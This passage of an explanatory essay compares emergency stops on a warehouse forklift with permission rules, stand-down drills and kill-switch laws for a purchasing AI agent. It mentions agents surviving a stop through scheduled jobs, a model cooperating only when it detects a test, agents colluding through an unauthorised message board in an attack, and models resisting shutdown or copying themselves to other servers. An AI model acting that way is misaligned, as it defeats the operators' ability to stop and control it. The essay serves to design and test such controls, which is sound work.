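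But someone has to decide which actions belong in this group. Yan also built a program that used a language model to sort tools by their consequences, based on their names and descriptions. When a user had forbidden a category of action, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. It assessed each tool in general rather than each call, although the consequences often depend on the call. For example, the same tool might upload a file to the company's private archive, which is routine, or to a public website, which would leak it.

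Reading is easy to overlook as a risk because it changes nothing. The agent may read a confidential contract without an approval prompt, then quote from it in an email that the supervisor approves without noticing the quotation. Small reversible actions can also become hard to undo when there are many of them. One wrong price in the stock system is easy to correct, but correcting 3,000 may take days.

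### The share of prompts that matter

Suppose the agent requests 1,000 actions and five of them are harmful. If every action needs a prompt, the share of prompts that matter is

5 / 1,000 = 0.5%

If 900 harmless actions run in a sandbox without a prompt, and the remaining 100 include all five harmful ones, the share is

5 / 100 = 5%

Now suppose the sorting puts one harmful action in the sandbox group and one harmless action among the prompts. The share becomes

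4 / 100 = 4%

The supervisor would hardly notice the difference, but one of the five harmful actions now runs without anyone having a chance to refuse it. The only loss may be a draft if the sandbox contains the action, but if the action is an order through an approved connection to a supplier, the warehouse receives the goods and has to pay for them.

Whether asking less often is still worthwhile depends on how carefully the person reads. A rough model of a tiring reviewer, using figures from Anthropic's testers, assumes that the reviewer refuses 17% of harmful actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, with the harmful actions spread evenly. A careful reviewer refuses 90% throughout.

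| Arrangement | Prompts | Share that matter | Harmful actions stopped by the tiring reviewer | Stopped by the careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for everything | 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.28 of 5 | 4.5 of 5 |
| Sandbox, perfect sorting | 100 | 5% | 0.55 of 5 | 4.5 of 5 |
| Sandbox, one harmful action misplaced | 100 | 4% | 0.44 of 5 | 3.6 of 5 |

The sandbox helps the tiring reviewer even with the sorting error. The error makes things worse for the careful reviewer, though few people stay careful through 1,000 prompts. The tiring reviewer stops few harmful actions in any arrangement in the table. Cutting nine tenths of the prompts doubles the number stopped, but more than four of the five harmful actions still go ahead.

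The model may be too pessimistic, since it assumes that people read prompts no better when more of them matter. The experiments on alarms suggest that people might read them better, but Yan's participants did not. Until there is better evidence, it's safer to design permissions so that a careless click can't do much damage.

### Permission rules for the purchasing agent

Each permission should cover one type of action within a stated scope. For the warehouse, the rules might look like this:

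| Action | Permission | Scope | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read stock records and price lists | no prompt | purchasing folder | when an administrator withdraws it |
| Draft orders and emails | no prompt | drafts folder | when an administrator withdraws it |
| Book lorries | one approval per task | hauliers on the approved list, up to €400 per booking | end of the task |
| Email suppliers | one approval per task | addresses in the supplier list, no attachments | end of the task |
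| Place an order | one approval per order | the items, quantity and price shown in the prompt | when the order is placed |
| Pay into a new bank account, or delete records permanently | one approval per action, never in advance | the account or records shown in the prompt | after the action |
| Change its own permissions or switch off its logs | always refused | – | – |

The gateway that handles the agent's tool calls should enforce these rules, not the model. It should also determine when a task has ended, for example when the supervisor closes it or at the end of the shift. The agent must not be able to extend its own permissions. The limits on an agent follow the same reasoning as those on a forklift bypass, but they apply to amounts and recipients instead of speed and distance.

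The program shouldn't turn repeated approvals into a permanent rule. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference. If the supervisor approves the same lorry booking every Monday, the program can suggest a narrow rule for an administrator to review when nobody is waiting for a lorry.

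Refusals need a scope as well. Salerno and colleagues recommend separating the refusal of one action from the refusal of a whole approach. If the supervisor refuses an order for wrap from one supplier because it is too expensive, the agent may look for a cheaper one. If she refuses because the warehouse has enough wrap, the agent should stop trying to buy more.

Notifications and blocks need separate settings. The supervisor can turn off the message that confirms each lorry booking, or collect these messages in a daily summary, without changing what the agent is allowed to do. If she mutes prompts during a meeting, the actions that need her approval wait. After an hour without an answer, the gateway refuses them and lists them in the summary. A late order for plastic wrap is a nuisance, but she can place it herself after the meeting.

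The last two rows should hold in every mode, including any mode that skips prompts. *Metis* (2026) describes a design in which certain checks on file locations and on reading secrets stay active even when a user bypasses permissions. But if the design's optional classifier then fails, the action goes ahead. A payment should be blocked if its check fails. Claude Code's auto mode has a category of actions that the classifier is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets outside the company, but this protection doesn't apply in other modes.

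The list of actions that nobody can pre-approve has to stay short. If it included every email, the supervisor would be clicking through dozens of prompts a day again. A payment to a supplier's new bank account may come up once a month, so the prompt still looks unusual. That prompt should show the supplier's name, the old and new account numbers, the amount, and a warning that the bank may not be able to return the money. The supervisor can then phone the supplier on a number she already has before she answers.

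## Testing the stop and proving that it works

So far, the forklift's stops and the purchasing agent's limits exist only as a design. A welded contactor or a server that still accepts a revoked credential can keep a well-designed stop from working without anyone noticing. The warehouse has to test its stops before relying on them, and keep testing them afterwards.

### The test programme for the forklift

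Before the first test, the designer should write down what each stop should do and how far the truck may travel during the stop. Otherwise the tester may accept whatever the truck does. The tests take place in a closed aisle, with a dark cylinder standing in for a person's leg.

The technician starts by triggering every stop device separately: each red button, each side of the bumper, the wireless handset, the overspeed stop and the scanner. To test the scanner, the technician places the cylinder at several points along the edge of the inner zone. Pressing a button shows only that at least one of its two channels works, so the technician also opens each channel alone and checks that the controller stops the truck and blocks a restart.

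The second step is to measure the stopping distance under the worst permitted conditions, with the heaviest pallet, at full speed, on worn brakes and down the steepest ramp. On level floor, the loaded truck slowed at 0.75 m/s² and needed 1.80 m. On a ramp that drops 3 cm per metre, gravity takes away about 0.29 m/s² of that, which leaves 0.46 m/s²:

d = 1.5 × 0.2 + 1.5² / (2 × 0.46) ≈ 0.30 + 2.45 = 2.75 m

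A barely noticeable ramp adds almost a metre to the stopping distance, so a zone that passed its test on flat ground is too short there. Limiting the truck to 1.1 m/s on the ramp reduces the distance to about 1.5 m. The technician should repeat each run several times and compare the longest result with the zone, because a truck that stops in time on average can still hit someone on a single run.

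Next, the technician cuts power and communication. With a pallet raised, the technician pulls the main battery connector, and the spring brake should grip while the pallet stays up. The technician then disconnects the scanner's cable and the radio network, and deliberately crashes the driving computer. One test should also lower the voltage gradually, which is harder to handle than a sudden cut because a slowly draining battery may leave the safety controller working but not the scanner.

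In the fourth step, the technician repeats the relevant tests with each permitted bypass active. In recovery mode, the buttons, the bumper and the overspeed stop must still work. The truck must not exceed 0.3 m/s, and the mode must end after 5 m or three minutes. A request from a second truck must fail. Testers probably skip this step more than any other because the usual checklist assumes that all protection is on.

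Last, the technician confirms that the truck doesn't restart by itself. After each latched stop, the technician releases the button, restores the power, reconnects the network and sends the truck a new delivery. The truck should stand still until somebody gives a separate start command. It helps to wait several minutes, because some programs retry a failed job on a timer. After the scanner's ordinary stop, however, the truck may resume by itself once the zone is clear.

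That exception must not apply to collisions. Perez recounts that in 2016 a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child, causing minor injuries, and resumed its patrol once the path was clear. A test with a soft dummy against the bumper would show whether the forklift also resumes after a collision once its path is clear.

The warehouse should repeat the whole programme after any change to the brakes, the scanner, the safety controller or the maximum load. Between changes, a shorter version every few months is enough for functions that are rarely triggered.

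### The stand-down drill

The equivalent test for software agents is a **stand-down drill**, in which the organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that it has stopped all activity and can no longer access any system. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that agents should get no access to systems until their owner is sure they will obey such an order. But obedience is the wrong thing to measure because, as the same article points out, a convincing instruction to stop is worth little if the AI can keep using its tools.

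To test the purchasing agent's stop, the warehouse could build a copy of its systems with invented suppliers and a fake bank. The drill should start while the agent is busy, with emails in the outbox, a script running and a job scheduled for the next morning. Whoever is on duty shouldn't know the time in advance, because the stopping time includes the minutes that person takes to notice a problem and find the command.

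After the order, the testers check the following:

1. They read the services' own logs to find the last call that any service accepted, and compare its time with the time of the order.
2. They try every credential the agent held, from a different machine, and expect each service to refuse it.
3. They look for child processes, scheduled jobs and queued messages that survived.
4. They wait until the longest-lived credential would have expired and the next scheduled job would have run, then check the logs again.

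In the fourth check, the drill runs overnight because a ten-minute drill would miss an agent that returns at six in the morning.

A drill may succeed only because the model cooperates or detects that it is being tested. In some drills, testers should therefore replace the model with a simple program that ignores every message and calls tools as fast as it can. If the gateway and the services stop this program, the stop doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

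The drill also has to include several agents working together. In the July attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to Homeland Security Newswire's account of an outside investigation. These were research systems with reduced safeguards, but testing any one of them alone could not have revealed what they did as a group.

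In the warehouse, suppose the purchasing agent hands lorry bookings to a second agent, and a third agent restarts stalled tasks. If only the purchasing agent is stopped, its bookings might still go ahead, or the third agent might treat the stop as a fault and restart the purchasing agent. The testers should stop each agent alone, to see which agent takes over its work, and then stop all three at once. If each agent makes five calls a second and revocation takes four seconds, the three agents can make up to 60 calls after the stop order, so the testers can treat a 61st call as a failure.

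### What a passed test can prove

Regular tests limit how long a hidden fault can persist. With yearly tests, the overspeed stop, which has one hidden failure every 50 years on average (0.02 per year), fails on about 1% of demands. Quarterly tests cut this to

0.02 × 0.25 / 2 = 0.25%

This assumes that the test finds every hidden failure. If it finds only a share c, the rest accumulate until a complete overhaul after L years, and the average becomes

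F = cλT/2 + (1 − c)λL/2

where λ is the failure rate and T the test interval. With an overhaul every ten years, the results are:

| Test interval | Test finds every failure | Test finds 90% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1% | 1.9% |
| Three months | 0.25% | 1.2% |
| One month | 0.08% | 1.1% |

In the right-hand column, testing monthly instead of quarterly makes almost no difference, because most of the risk comes from failures the test can't find. Improving the test would help more than running it more often. For example, a truck whose brake is too weak for a full load will pass every month if it is tested empty on a level floor.

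Counting successes answers a different question, namely how often the stop fails when someone triggers it. If it fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that 30 successes leave plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one for which

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 9.5%. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n. Thirty perfect drills are therefore compatible with a stop that fails almost one time in ten:

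| True failure rate of the stop | Chance that it passes 30 drills |
|---|---|
| 1% | 74% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 4% |

If one of the 30 drills fails, the bound rises to about 15%. The team can repair the fault, but it shouldn't then keep the other 29 successes and discard the failure. The repaired system is a new one, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the team needs about 3,000 drills without a failure. On a forklift, one drill per working day would take twelve years, and the brakes would change in that time. Software drills are quicker. If each shortened drill takes ten seconds in a simulated warehouse, 3,000 of them fit into a night. But repeating one situation 3,000 times only shows that the stop works in that situation. The drills have to vary the load, timing and faults roughly as real emergencies would, and nobody knows the distribution of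 real emergencies well. Updating the model or the gateway also makes the old results less relevant.

Evidence about the design has to carry the rest. Suppose that the gateway and the credential service can each stop the agent alone, and that each has passed 100 drills with the other switched off. Each bound is then about 3%. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is at most

0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009, or 0.09%

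with 200 drills instead of 3,000. (The confidence is slightly lower, because both bounds have to hold.) The weak point is the word "independently". If 5% of each layer's failures have a shared cause, such as a common login server, the result rises to about 0.23%. The drills would hardly ever expose such a rare cause. Somebody has to look for it in the wiring, the network plan and the list of people with administrator access.

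### What to monitor between tests

Records of everyday operation can reveal problems that no scheduled test includes. The controller and the supervisor's screen already produce most of the data the warehouse needs:

| Record | Pattern | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in bypass | rising on one truck | a fault that nobody has repaired |
| Overdue bypasses | many, with extensions by the same manager | spare parts arrive late, or the time limit is unrealistic |
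| Repeated bypasses | the same reason each time | a fault in the design or the building, such as a badly placed rack post |
| Spurious stops | a gradual rise | a dirty scanner window or looser wrapping |
| Spurious stops | a sudden fall | a successful repair, or a scanner that somebody has covered or bypassed |
| Alarms silenced without action | one alarm accounts for most | a nuisance alarm that needs another review |
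| Alarms silenced without action | all kinds, on one shift | an overloaded supervisor |
| Real demands | more than the designer assumed | a hazard that somebody should remove at its source |

The last row matters because risk depends on how often the protection has to act as well as how reliable it is. Suppose the designer expected the overspeed stop to act once in ten years. With quarterly tests, it would fail when needed about once in 4,000 years per truck. If the records show one real demand a year, it would fail about once in 400 years, even though the stop is just as reliable. Someone should find out why the truck keeps going too fast. Each real demand that ends in a proper stop also counts as a more realistic test than most.

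If recovery mode is normally used four times a month and the uses are independent, the chance of a month with no bypasses is e⁻⁴, or about 2%. When a month has no recorded bypasses, something has probably changed. The site may have moved the rack post, which would be a good result, but people may also have found a way to free trucks that leaves no record, or the logging may have failed. The maintenance records help to distinguish these cases. If trucks got stuck five times and nobody requested a bypass, somebody should ask how they got out.

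Managers can produce the same false zero by setting a target. If a shift earns praise for a low number of bypasses, its technicians have a reason to use tape. The warehouse should reward technicians for reporting the rack post, and judge the bypass figures only alongside spurious stops and repairs.

### How often real systems were stopped

Tests like these don't show whether anyone will use a working stop. The incident study in Perez's article (second version, October 2026) is a rare attempt to count how often AI systems are stopped. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded reports in the AI Incident Database for what, if anything, stopped the system. Of the 1,213 incidents in which AI was central to the harm, 972, or about 80%, involved no stop. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete didn't count as a stop.

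The other 241 incidents ended in these ways:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order by a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical stop inside the system | 32 |

Of the cases where nothing stopped the system, 632 were coded as having no stop even though one was possible, and 340 as having a stop that somebody could have used but didn't. Testing a button or a gateway would not have helped in those 340 cases, which supports running unannounced drills that include the people on duty.

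The 80% figure isn't the failure rate of attempts to stop an AI system, because the database collects reported harms and near harms, and an incident that someone quietly stops in time is less likely to be included. For example, it doesn't record the times a forklift successfully brakes for a worker.

The coding is also uncertain. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of cases, but coders often agree by chance when most cases have the same answer. Two coders who each picked "no stop" at random four times in five would agree on roughly two thirds of the cases. The models agreed on whether a stop would have been feasible in only about 60% of cases. Perez resolved the disagreements using rules fixed in advance and re-examined 24 hard cases on which the models agreed, changing five. Resolving the contested cases the other way would raise the share without a stop to about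 86%, so the broad finding seems fairly robust within this database.

The collection contains less evidence about software agents. Only 120 of the incidents involved systems that acted over several steps with little supervision, and most of these systems were vehicles or robots. Of those 120 incidents, 30 lacked a technical means of stopping the system, and only six of the 30 involved software agents. Only two incidents in the whole collection involved a system that resisted being stopped, but this is weak reassurance because most of the incidents predate the agents of 2026.

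### What the law requires

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything. Three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide a way to stop an AI system in operation. The other four act on a service or its use, for example by suspending the service. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may run again.

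Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to let a human overseer stop the system in a safe state. The maker has to build the stop and describe it to the customer, whose staff operate it. Perez points out that no public authority may use it. Authorities can take a system off the market, and the European Commission can require providers to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

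Article 14 doesn't apply yet, because an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The warehouse's purchasing agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk anyway, since that category covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, will matter more for the forklift. It replaces a 2006 directive but keeps its basic rules on emergency stops, including that releasing the button must not restart the machine. For autonomous mobile machines, it adds a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from the machine and stop it remotely. The machine must not be able to operate when that function is inactive, so a truck must not keep running after it loses contact with the supervisor's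 screen.

Two US bills take opposite positions on who should decide to stop an AI system. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on 23 July. The bill would let the secretary of Homeland Security order a company to limit or shut down a model, and the company would have to comply. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, it would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Possible triggers include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction and unintended AI behaviour causing at least ten deaths.

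The orders would be graduated, so a company might first have to reduce the model's computing power or switch off one capability, much as a supervisor can narrow an agent's permissions before terminating it. Officials could check compliance through audits, operating data and inspections. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports that penalties could reach $2 million a day for violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

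Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch in advanced models sold in the United States, but let the companies decide when to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul objected. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the subject first. Congress had not enacted a federal regime for stopping AI when Perez completed the October version.

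Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, told Reason that a kill switch mandate could create "a sort of false baseline of safety", which companies would meet and not exceed. This is a real risk if the law only requires a switch to exist. The objection is weaker against a law that requires demanding tests, because a company would have to show that its switch works while several agents are running and the network is failing.

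California has come closest to asking for such tests. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) recounts that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a kill-switch duty, in 2024, but moved towards the idea after attacks by AI agents in summer 2026. On 18 September, State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked state agencies for recommendations on several possible duties, including a kill switch for frontier models (the most capable ones), with an independent organisation verifying "on an ongoing basis" that it works.

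The agencies' November report recommends verified shutdown protocols and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds that independent bodies would test the procedures periodically to check that a model can't resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The report also acknowledges that models already running on other people's servers are hard to disable.

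The recommendations are not binding without legislation, and lawmakers could not introduce bills until they returned on 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state has until May 2027 to publish its criteria for the independent organisations, so verification under them will not start soon.

Examiners will find it hard to stay independent if the companies choose and pay them. Rif Saurous of the auditing nonprofit METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The report suggests that the state could assign auditors to companies instead. A warehouse can do something similar on a small scale by having a technician from another site run the annual tests.

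### Conditions for restarting

A stop also has to end, and pressure to resume work grows with every hour. The conditions for resuming can be very detailed, as they were for the Boeing 737 MAX. One of these aircraft crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Perez notes that the FAA grounded the type in March 2019 on preliminary evidence. The FAA lifted the order 20 months later.

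The FAA's conditions of November 2020 covered more than software. The new version of MCAS had to compare two sensors and could no longer push the nose down repeatedly. Airlines also had to reroute some wiring, correct a warning that appears when the two sensors disagree, and train their pilots in a simulator. Each aircraft needed a sensor test and a flight without passengers before it returned to service, because months in storage can cause new faults even when the design is sound.

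Regulators didn't agree on every condition for approving the aircraft. Part of the emergency had been a false warning from the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the controls to warn of a stall, which nobody could silence. When Europe's aviation agency approved the aircraft in January 2021, it also allowed crews to pull a circuit breaker to silence a stick shaker that had activated falsely.

AI has few comparable rules. Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 after the government's order, then restored access in stages after training a classifier that blocked the method people had used to get round the safeguards. Perez describes this as a structured reopening, which current AI laws almost entirely neglect. The California report does address reopening. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state would lift a shutdown order once the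 imminent danger had passed, and its emergency office would investigate after each order. But the danger may have passed only because the model is off, so lifting the order should also depend on finding the cause and showing in a drill that the repair works.

After any stop that involved contact with a person or a failure in the stop path, the forklift can return to service once a technician has identified and repaired the cause, the forklift has passed the tests that the fault could have affected, with a full load, and someone other than the repairer has signed the release. It then spends its first shift at reduced speed in an aisle closed to pedestrians. If nobody can find the cause, the forklift stays in the workshop even if it passes every test, because an intermittent fault can easily stay hidden through 30 tests.
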